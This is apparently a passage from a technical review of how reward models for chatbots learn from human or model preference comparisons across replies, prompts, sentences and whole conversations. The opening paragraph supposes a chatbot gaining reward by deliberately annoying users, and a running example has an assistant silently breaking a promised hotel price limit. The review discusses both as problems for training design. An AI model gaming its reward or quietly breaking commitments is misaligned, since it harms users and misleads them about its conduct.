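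In a conversation, what the user writes next depends on the chatbot's last reply. Suppose the reward model adds 3 points to every reply in conversations where the user is complaining. If training added up the scores of several turns, the chatbot could gain points by annoying the user. With potential shaping, the agent would lose these points later, but here it keeps them. Training that scores each turn separately avoids this problem because the chatbot gets no credit for the next turn.

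The scores only rank replies to the same prompt. That is enough for a program that generates many replies to a prompt and keeps the best. Average scores can also be used to compare versions of a model if every version answers the same prompts, because the constants then cancel. Ouyang and colleagues chose between versions this way, using a validation set. The constants don't cancel if the versions answer different prompts, or if a program blocks every reply that scores below zero.

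People do use scores across prompts. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) uses reward-model scores and a threshold to decide which prompts to rewrite before training. These decisions matched the majority of human judges in 76.7 per cent of cases, while the reward model's choices between replies matched them in 71.4 per cent. In that test, decisions based on the level of the scores were therefore no less reliable than ordinary comparisons, although the two tasks may not be equally hard. The result is also weak evidence about reward models trained purely on comparisons, because the study selected prompts with ArmoRM, which is built on absolute ratings.

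Some ways of selecting prompts don't depend on the constant. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) selects the prompts whose predicted preferences between replies vary most, and the constant cancels in each prediction. Training on the top tenth of prompts gave a better model than training on the full set, which reached its best result after 64 per cent of the data.

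Another option is to ask for absolute scores. Ziegler and colleagues found in early tests that people struggled to give them consistently, but a language model can do the scoring. In *AIR* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B scored four replies to each prompt one at a time. Chatbots trained on the results scored 1.4 points higher on average than those trained on a specialised reward model's scores. *AIR* turned the scores into same-prompt pairs for DPO, so the training still discarded the absolute levels.

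### Comparing replies to different prompts

To learn how prompts' levels compare, a program needs comparisons between replies to different prompts, like matches between two chess clubs. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, collected such comparisons for Reddit summaries and for requests to an assistant. They took one reply to each prompt, paired it at random with a reply to another prompt, and asked which reply better answered its own prompt. ChatGPT judged about 50,000 comparisons, including some between replies to the same prompt, and people judged another 2,000.

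People could compare replies to different prompts, though they agreed a little less often than on same-prompt pairs. They agreed 62 per cent of the time for summaries, compared with 69 per cent on same-prompt pairs, and 68.8 per cent for the assistant, compared with 70.1 per cent. The annotators also preferred one reply 71 per cent of the time when the same-prompt data had shown no difference, because both replies had won, or both had lost, against another reply to their own prompt. In one example where both had lost, a person preferred a reply that suggested a bath for an itchy dog to one that refused to give a chili recipe.

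In 48 per cent of cases where one reply had won its same-prompt comparison and the other had lost, the annotators did not prefer the winner. Bansal and colleagues take this as evidence that preferences depend on context. A simpler explanation is that the better of two poor replies may well be worse than the weaker of two good ones, which same-prompt comparisons cannot show.

DPO can't learn from these pairs directly, because $Z(x)$ no longer cancels. The authors' method, joint preference optimisation (JPO), uses the probability of the prompt and reply together:

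$$\beta\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x,y)} = \beta\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} .$$

The second term on the right serves the same purpose as $\beta\log Z(x)$. It lets the program represent one prompt's replies as better overall by making that prompt more probable. If both replies have the same prompt, the term cancels and JPO becomes DPO.

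The researchers trained the language model Mistral-7B with each method and had ChatGPT compare its replies with reference replies to 500 new prompts. JPO won 5.2 percentage points more often than DPO on summaries and 3.3 points more often on assistant requests. But JPO had about twice as many comparisons to learn from, because it used those between replies to different prompts as well as those between replies to the same prompt. When both methods had the same number of comparisons, and half of JPO's were between replies to different prompts, JPO won 71.9 per cent of the time on summaries, still 4.2 points more than DPO. Training only on comparisons between replies to different prompts gave a win rate of 71.7 per cent.

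These results show that training a good summariser does not require same-prompt comparisons. They are weaker evidence about human raters, because ChatGPT both supplied the training answers and judged the outcome. Summaries are also an easy case, since every prompt sets the same task. Bansal and colleagues expect trouble when comparing replies to very different prompts, such as requests for a fried rice recipe and for help stealing a neighbour's wifi. The best reply to the second may be a refusal, so a rater would have to weigh the helpfulness of one reply against the harmlessness of the other.

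Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) make a more theoretical argument in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They point out that the Bradley-Terry model does not require a common prompt, and argue that mixing prompts should reduce rating errors. Suppose the quality of replies to one prompt follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, and raters err according to the Bradley-Terry model. They then order 67.5 per cent of same-prompt pairs correctly. If the prompts' average quality also varies, with a variance of 3, the total variance across prompts is 4. Raters then order 77.8 per cent of pairs from different prompts correctly, because the differences in quality are larger. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of such curves, expected accuracy is at least as high for pairs from different prompts as for same-prompt pairs.

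The proof assumes that raters judge a given difference in quality equally well within and across prompts. The lower agreement in the study by Bansal and colleagues suggests this may not be quite true. Higher accuracy also does not necessarily mean more useful answers. In the example, three quarters of the variance in the differences comes from the prompts and a quarter from the replies, just as a runner and a robot on its back differ mainly in their situations.

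The same three researchers address this in a later paper. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, measure a comparison's information by the *Fisher information*, which for a simple reward model is

$$p(1-p)\,(\Phi_1-\Phi_2)(\Phi_1-\Phi_2)^{\top}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the rater prefers the first reply, and $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ are lists of numbers that each describe a prompt and its reply. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the rater is equally likely to prefer either reply, and about 0.05 when the rater prefers one of them 95 per cent of the time. The best pairs are therefore close in quality but different in other respects. Such pairs are easier to find when the two replies may answer different prompts.

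The experiments used three language models and two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. In each round, the program drew 500 prompts with ten replies each, which gives 22,500 same-prompt pairs and millions of pairs across prompts. It then used one of eight rules to select between 125 and 1,000 pairs for rating. In most cases, the reward model learned more per rated pair from comparisons across prompts. The gain was largest for the rule that picks pairs whose predicted preference is closest to fifty-fifty, as expected if the wider pool contains closer matches.

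Shen and colleagues tested the reward models by how well they ranked 500 replies to the same prompt. The gain is therefore in ordinary same-prompt ranking, and the tests do not show whether scores became more accurate across prompts. An existing reward model also judged all the comparisons. It automatically applies one scale to every prompt, but if it was trained on same-prompt comparisons, the differences between its scores for different prompts are partly arbitrary.

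Counting answers also ignores how much human raters have to read. A rater comparing replies across prompts must read two prompts to give one answer, while a rater ranking nine replies to the same prompt reads one prompt and produces 36 pairs. For long prompts, the extra reading could easily outweigh the gain per answer from comparing across prompts.

### What one-step training hides

A chatbot's reward scores also have more than one interpretation, as Knox and colleagues argue in their 2023 paper. Suppose a user asks for help with a tax return. One reply gives general advice, and the other asks which country the user lives in. The question gives the user no immediate help but leads to a better conversation.

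| Reply | Value now | Value of the rest of the conversation | Total | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General advice | 1 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Question about the country | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A rater who judges only the immediate reply chooses the advice with probability 0.73. A rater who thinks ahead chooses the question with probability 0.88, whether they compare totals or regrets. In every case the program fits one score to each reply using the same loss, without specifying what the rater compared.

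As with any one-step comparison, the discount factor does not affect the learned scores. Training then favours the reply with the highest score and ignores later turns, which is equivalent to a discount factor of zero between turns. Within a reply, the model writes one word or part of a word at a time and receives the score at the end, and Stiennon and colleagues use a discount factor of 1.

Ignoring the future is reasonable for a summary with no later turns, but Knox and colleagues call it an unexplained decision for a chatbot that holds conversations, since rewards in a sequential task are supposed to add up over time. If raters compare regret instead, the scores are optimal advantages, which include a reply's later consequences, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is right for any discount factor. The program and the resulting chatbot are the same under both readings.

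The regret reading would also determine the constant for each prompt, because the best reply always has an advantage of 0. If a program could find the best reply to a prompt, it could subtract that reply's score from the score of every reply. Knox and colleagues tried this on 90 small grids with simulated raters who compared regrets. Agents that treated the shifted scores as rewards behaved the same as agents that always took the highest-scoring action. Knox and colleagues still advise against the shift in practice, because it could change the best policy if raters had actually judged by partial return.

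Their main evidence for regret comes from the delivery game, and it is uncertain how well that evidence applies to people who rate text. Raters' choices between replies to the same prompt fit the totals of 3 and 5 in the tax example exactly as well as the advantages of −2 and 0. Whether the scores are read as totals or advantages starts to matter when someone adds them up over a conversation. Adding up advantages does no harm, but adding up totals counts the later turns twice, once in the first reply's score and again in their own.

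## Comparing whole conversations and parts of conversations

Scores for single replies don't measure how good a conversation was as a whole. Raters could judge that directly by comparing two whole conversations. They could also compare pieces smaller than a reply, such as single sentences. This choice determines what counts as the starting state and what counts as the length.

| What the rater compares | Starting state | Length | Whose words it contains |
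|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences | The text before each sentence, usually different | One sentence | The chatbot's |
| Two replies to the same prompt | The conversation so far, the same for both | One reply | The chatbot's |
| Two conversations with a common opening | The first message, or an assigned scenario | Several turns | The chatbot's and the user's |
| Two conversations with different openings | Two different first messages | Several turns | The chatbot's and the user's |

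There are also cases in between, such as comparing the three turns that follow a shared history.

In a conversation, the user's turns also affect the result. Suppose one way of starting a lesson works with 60 per cent of students and another with 40 per cent. A rater sees one lesson of each kind and prefers whichever succeeded. The rater will prefer the better start 36 per cent of the time and the worse start 16 per cent of the time. In the remaining 48 per cent, both lessons succeed or both fail. Nearly a third of the clear preferences therefore favour the worse start, although the rater has made no mistake. This is the lottery-ticket problem again, and giving both conversations the same opening doesn't solve it, because one user may still be more cooperative than the other.

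Restarting a conversation is also harder than generating a second response to the same prompt, because the person remembers the first conversation. The dialogue experiments below avoid this by using a second language model to simulate the user.

### A broken promise

Suppose a user planning a trip asks the assistant to recommend only hotels under £100 a night, and the assistant agrees. In one conversation it keeps to the limit, but in the other it recommends a £180 hotel in the third turn without mentioning the price. Both conversations end with a request for a packing list, and the two lists are equally good.

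Same-prompt comparison never compares these two lists with each other, because they follow different conversations. It compares each list with another written after the same conversation, so the broken promise is on both sides and doesn't affect the result. It can catch the problem earlier, in the third turn, if the program happens to sample one reply that respects the limit and one that doesn't. That comparison would show that the £180 recommendation was the worse reply, but not how much worse the whole conversation had become.

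A rater who reads both conversations from the beginning can prefer the one in which the assistant kept its promise, but a rater who sees only the last few turns doesn't know about the promise. Even if that rater did know, they would have to disregard it under the 2017 rule not to worry about how the agent got into its situation.

Even a rater's correct judgement is useless if the reward model can't represent the reason for it. Suppose each conversation has five replies, and the model scores each reply using only the user's latest message as context. The £180 hotel may be a perfectly good answer to "Where should I stay?", so all ten replies score 1. Both conversations total 5, and the model predicts that raters will be evenly split. If the model's input also includes the promise, it can give the hotel reply −1. The totals are then 5 and 3, and the model predicts that 88 per cent of raters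 will prefer the conversation in which the promise was kept.

A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current state and action, so whether it can express the promise depends on what the state includes. For a chatbot, the state is normally the whole conversation so far, which includes the promise. But the promise may be missing if a program drops or summarises old turns, or scores an extract without the text before it. A robot's state usually covers a single moment, with no record of what happened earlier, so researchers working on control tasks have had to add that record.

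### Rewards that depend on history

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, give the reward function a memory. They write the total reward $G$ of a run as

$$G = \sum_t R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t,s_t,a_t),$$

where $h$ is the memory and $\delta$ is the rule that updates it after each step. A neural network learns both $R$ and $\delta$. In the travel example, $h$ could record that the assistant had agreed to a limit and, later, that it had broken it.

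One of their test tasks closely resembles the promise. An agent moves around a square and earns a reward for standing in a treasure zone, but only if it has first picked up a key elsewhere. The state includes the agent's position but nothing about the key, so two runs can end in the same place, doing the same thing, and deserve different scores. A reward model that scored each step separately predicted the totals with a mean squared error of 7.8, while models with a memory had errors between 0.4 and 0.5.

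The agent needs the memory too. Early and colleagues also trained agents on the true reward without including in their input whether they had the key, and these agents did poorly. Similarly, if an early promise is no longer in the text that a chatbot can read, no reward model can train it to keep that promise.

In these experiments, a program labeled each run with its total reward, which is more informative than a comparison. The results show that a network can recover a history-dependent reward, but not how many human comparisons that would take.

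The method also assumes that the memory is updated by the conversation but doesn't affect what happens next. This is reasonable for a rater who reads a finished transcript, but not for a user who rates their own conversation, because someone annoyed about the £180 hotel will probably write differently afterwards.

The Preference Transformer of Kim and colleagues learns from comparisons directly. It gives each step of a clip a reward $\hat r_t$ that depends on all the steps up to that point, and a weight $w_t$ that depends on the whole clip. The weights add up to 1, and the clip's score is

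$$\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t .$$

The weights let the model treat one moment as decisive. In a clip of a four-legged robot in a maze, the weight rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal. In another clip, it rose sharply when the robot flipped over. A broken promise in a conversation could similarly receive a large weight.

The table shows average scores for agents trained on the authors' own comparisons, with the true reward for reference.

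| Tasks | True reward | Each step scored separately | History, equal weights | History and learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

History alone helped on two groups of tasks and hurt on the third. The larger gains came with the learned weights, but that model also used a different type of network, which may explain part of the improvement. The gains don't prove that the human answers depended on history, because the Preference Transformer also did well with a simulated rater that only added up rewards. Kim and colleagues suggest that access to the history helps it learn rewards that are easier to train on.

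A double backflip is a clearer case because the state does not record how many times the robot has turned over, so a reward for single steps can't distinguish the first rotation from the second. With 300 human answers, the one-legged robot Hopper learned to turn twice in each jump when trained with the history-dependent model, but not with the model that scored each step separately.

The history in this model covers only the length of a clip. If the assistant made its promise before the extract began, neither the rater nor the reward model would have access to it. An extract therefore has to include the turn in which the assistant made the promise, or at least a note of it.

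### Sentences from different texts

Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O on text as well as on robots. They trained GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to write less toxic text. At each training step, the model wrote two continuations for each of eight prompts from a collection meant to provoke toxic text. Each continuation had at most 64 tokens, which are words or parts of words.

Two rival methods compared the two continuations of each prompt, which gave eight pairs. For SP3O, the program split the continuations into sentences and paired the sentences at random, so the two sentences in a pair usually followed different text. A toxicity classifier, rather than people, scored every sentence from 0 to 1, and a sentence won if its score was at least 0.05 lower than the other's.

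SP3O reduced toxicity more than online DPO for the same amount of change to the original model, and did about as well as P3O. When Assmus and colleagues let the model write longer texts, up to 128 or 256 tokens, SP3O reached low toxicity in fewer training steps, while the other two methods became slower. But the balance between toxicity and change to the model stayed about the same for each method.

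The likely reason is that SP3O gets many more judgments from about the same amount of text. If each of the 16 continuations has four sentences, SP3O has 32 pairs to compare, and if the continuations are four times as long, it has 128. The rival methods have eight pairs at either length. The extra judgments add little work for a classifier, but a person would have to make a separate decision for every pair.

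Toxicity is also unusually easy to judge out of context, because an insult is still an insult without the rest of its paragraph. By contrast, a sentence recommending a £180 hotel looks harmless on its own. This test is therefore good evidence for mixing starting states when the quality being judged is visible in the sentence itself, but it provides no evidence for cases like the broken promise.

### Scoring parts of a reply

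A program can learn to score parts of a reply even when raters compare only whole replies. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with existing preference data in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*. Their program cuts each reply into short segments, scores each segment given the prompt and all the text before it, and fits the average score to the raters' choices. A new segment begins wherever the next token is hard for the language model to predict, which tends to happen at the start of a new phrase or idea.

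Researchers trained the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3-mini with rewards for units of different sizes. GPT models judged the resulting chatbots' answers to two sets of test questions.

| What receives a score | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Win rate on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 27.1% | 31.3% |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| Segment | 31.1% | 34.0% |
| Single token | 27.8% | 27.2% |

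Segments, which were longer than tokens but shorter than sentences, gave the best results. Intermediate sizes were often best for robots too. Neither tokens nor sentences were reliably better than whole replies. Yin and colleagues think a token often means too little by itself to deserve a score.

They also took a reward model that had learned to score whole replies and used it to score segments. After training with these scores, the chatbot's win rate on AlpacaEval was 14.4 per cent, down from 18.9 per cent before. Taranovic and colleagues had found a similar problem with robot arms, where scores fitted to whole segments became less reliable as the pieces got shorter. Both results suggest that a model should score units of the size it was fitted to, or explicitly learn scores for smaller units.

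The hidden constant from the robot experiments is also a problem here. The later training adds up the scores, so if the constant is positive, a reply with more segments gets a higher total. Subtracting the overall average from every score should remove the constant, but it lowered the win rate from 19.6 per cent with no correction to 17.3 per cent. Subtracting a different average for each position in the reply gave the 31.1 per cent in the table. Typical scores evidently change over the course of a reply, which a single constant can't correct.

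### Where two conversations should part

Having raters compare two conversations requires choosing how much history the two should share. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, tested this with one language model playing a teacher and another playing a student. The student may like discussions and dislike lectures, for example, and the teacher doesn't know this beforehand. A large model, Gemini Ultra, supplied the preferences.

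They trained teachers on three kinds of comparison:

- Two replies after the same history, where the judge has to predict which will be better for the rest of the lesson.
- Two replies after the same history, where the program first plays both lessons to the end and the judge compares the finished lessons.
- Two whole lessons that share only the initial prompt.

With standard RLHF, the teacher trained on whole lessons beat the first kind of teacher 60 per cent of the time and the second kind 59 per cent. A smaller language model judged these matches. When Gemini Ultra judged the matches against the first kind, the teacher trained on whole lessons won 55 per cent with a 770-million-parameter model and 82 per cent with a 3-billion-parameter one.

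The first two kinds of teacher did about equally well against each other, so seeing how the lesson turned out made little difference as long as the two lessons were identical up to the reply being compared. One of several explanations Lang and colleagues offer is that such comparisons are purely local. A teacher can learn from them how best to continue a lesson that has gone wrong, but not that it should have avoided that situation. This is the same problem as in the corridor with two doors, since the teacher's earlier turns largely decide which situation it faces later.

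Their own method, multi-turn preference optimisation, defines the value of a reply in the middle of a lesson as the chance that the finished lesson will beat one played from the very beginning, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Suppose the student has lost interest by the fifth turn. Even the best reply may then lead to a lesson that loses four times out of five to a fresh one. Its value is then about 0.2, so training steers the teacher away from losing the student's interest. The better variant of this method beat the teacher trained on local comparisons 72 per cent of the time with the smaller model and 95 per cent with the larger.

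The experiment does not isolate the effect of the comparisons. The teachers trained on single replies were also trained with a different algorithm, and the estimates of how a lesson would continue became outdated as the teacher changed. In the Gemini Ultra tests, the model that judged the teachers had also supplied the training preferences, so those results measure how well each teacher learned that model's preferences.

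Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, compare conversations that are identical up to the turn where the agent made a mistake. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to negotiate, cooperate and compete with another speaker in assigned roles. When a conversation goes badly, GPT-4o identifies the mistaken turn. The program returns to just before that turn, generates five new conversations from there and keeps the best one if it beats the original. GPT-4o then selects the part of the new conversation responsible for the improvement, and the program pairs it with an equally long part of the failed one.

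They give two reasons for the late start. If a program compares whole conversations, it also marks down the good turns before the mistake. The longer two conversations run separately, the more likely one went better because the other speaker was easier to deal with.

Their results support only part of this argument. Two copies of the agent talked to each other, and GPT-4o rated how far they achieved their goals on a scale from 0 to 10. Training on pairs of conversations that started at the opening gave 8.29. Starting just before the mistake and keeping everything that followed gave 8.19, so the late start did not help by itself. Cutting both conversations in each pair to three turns raised the score to 8.40. The differences are small and come from one round of testing, but the benefit seems to have come from removing irrelevant turns and matching the lengths.

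The two studies complement each other. Lang and colleagues show what a program misses if it learns only from choices between replies that follow the same history. Ma and colleagues start with whole conversations that failed and look for the turn responsible. A system could use whole conversations to find which histories are bad, and short stretches to work out what to change.

Neither study compared conversations with different openings, so the case for or against doing so rests on analogy. The robot results suggest that comparing clips with different starting states is useful when the agent's own actions determine which starting state it will face. A chatbot normally doesn't choose a user's first message. Its replies affect only what comes later, which pairs with a common opening already cover. There is therefore less reason to mix openings when training a chatbot than to mix starting states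 when training a robot. This argument is weaker if the assistant remembers users between conversations, because its replies may then affect how later conversations begin.

Giving two runs a common opening can also take a lot of work for agents that carry out long tasks with software tools, because files, accounts and web pages must be in the same condition both times. In Lang and colleagues' terms, a tool call is an action, and its result takes the place of the user's answer. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of conversations over several turns, describes DMPO, a version of DPO for such agents. When Ma and colleagues applied DMPO to dialogue, its goal score was 8.28, compared with 8.29 for their other method trained on whole conversations. This result is little evidence of how DMPO would perform on runs with hundreds of tool calls. The comparison with robots is closer for those runs,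 but it is still only an analogy.

### How many turns to compare

Ma and colleagues also varied the length of the stretches used in training. The table gives the goal scores, again rated by GPT-4o.

| Turns in each stretch | Two copies of the agent | Agent with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.81 | 7.53 |
| 1 | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| 3 | 8.40 | 8.10 |
| 5 | 8.34 | 8.09 |
| Chosen by GPT-4o for each pair | 8.56 | 8.13 |

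Segments of three turns were clearly better than segments of one, and segments of five were no better than segments of three. GPT-4o chose three turns in 89 per cent of cases, but letting it choose the length still gave a higher score than always using three, at least when the agent talked to a copy of itself.

This result differs from that of the toxicity test, where short pieces did best, because the two experiments held different things equal. Assmus and colleagues kept the amount of text about equal, so shorter pieces meant more answers. Ma and colleagues kept the number of pairs about equal, so longer stretches meant more text for each answer. The two experiments are direct evidence that, in language as in robotics, results on length depend on what the experimenter holds equal.

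Neither experiment shows how much of a conversation a person should read. GPT-4o rated whole conversations in every row of the table, and only the part used for training changed. The 2017 reasoning about rating time probably applies to text, since a rater has to understand the situation before judging it. This may take much longer for a conversation, where someone judging turns 20 to 22 may first have to read the previous 19. Longer extracts would then add relatively little rating time, but this is an analogy, and these experiments did not time any raters.

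Equal length matters for a mathematical reason as well. In the derivation by Ma and colleagues, the score of each turn contains an unknown constant, $\beta\log Z$, which is the same for every turn. If the winning stretch has $T_w$ turns and the losing one $T_l$, the difference between their scores contains

$$(T_w - T_l)\,\beta\log Z .$$

The leftover constant disappears only if the winning and losing stretches have the same number of turns. When the losing stretch was longer, with three turns against one or five against three, training broke down and the agent could no longer hold a conversation. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the constant. Another possible cause is that the model can satisfy such pairs by making the extra losing turns very unlikely, which damages its language.

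Matching the lengths has the same drawback as it had for robots, since pairs with equally many turns can't show whether an additional turn is worth the user's time. Comparisons of whole conversations can show this because each conversation runs to its own end, so the lengths can differ. Lang and colleagues avoid the constant by having a model judge the two finished conversations directly instead of adding up scores for turns.

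They also tested this on a task with a known true score. A model playing a car dealer tried to sell at the highest price, and the simulated preferences depended only on the final sale prices. The dealer trained on these preferences earned an average reward of 58.6, compared with 58.4 for one trained directly on the prices. Comparisons of whole conversations can thus teach an agent to plan over several turns, at least when the preferences depend on one clear outcome.

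### Who judged, and how well people agree

People play a smaller part in these experiments than they did in the early work on robots.

| Work | What the judge compared or rated | Who supplied the training answers | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assmus and colleagues | Sentences | A toxicity classifier | The same classifier |
| Yin and colleagues | Whole replies | Existing preference collections | GPT models |
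| Ma and colleagues | Whole conversations | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Lang and colleagues, lessons | Whole conversations | Gemini Ultra | Gemini Ultra and a smaller model |
| Lang and colleagues, car sales | Whole conversations | A program using the sale price | The sale price |

None of these experiments measured how often two people prefer the same conversation, or how that changes with the number of turns. Bansal and colleagues found agreement of about 70 per cent for single replies, but this may not hold for conversations.

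The nearest human evidence comes from a small check by Ma and colleagues, in which three of the authors independently reviewed GPT-4o's choices for 40 pairs. On average, they judged the turn it had identified as at fault to be correct in 68 per cent of pairs, wrong in 5 per cent and ambiguous in 27 per cent. For the segment it had selected, the figures were 63, 4 and 33 per cent. The reviewers mostly called a choice ambiguous because it seemed reasonable but they couldn't tell whether it was the best one. These figures average the reviewers' verdicts and don't show how often the reviewers agreed with one another.

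Longer conversations could lower agreement because people remember different parts. Suppose one rater weighs all the turns equally, another counts only the last three, and the differences between the two assistants vary independently from turn to turn. The raters would always agree about three-turn conversations, but they would agree about only 75 per cent of six-turn conversations and 67 per cent of twelve-turn ones. Early and colleagues cite psychological research in which people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. A rater who does this might forgive the £180 hotel because the packing list was so good.

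Agreement could also rise with length. If one assistant is steadily more helpful, the difference is easier to see over ten turns than over one. Similarly, people comparing two robots agreed more once one was clearly doing better. Experiments are needed to show which effect is stronger, and the answer probably depends on whether the assistants differ steadily in quality or one has a single lapse early on.

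Raters can also disagree because they are answering different questions. One rater may prefer the conversation in which the dealer got the higher price, while another may prefer the one in which the dealer negotiated better but met a stubborn customer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes answered against their own judgement to teach it how they thought it should behave.

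They expect their training and rewording methods to be useful for language models that make longer sequences of decisions, but did not test this. In a 2026 revision of their paper, they wrote that, to their knowledge, developers had not yet widely adopted preferences over multi-turn conversations in chatbot training.
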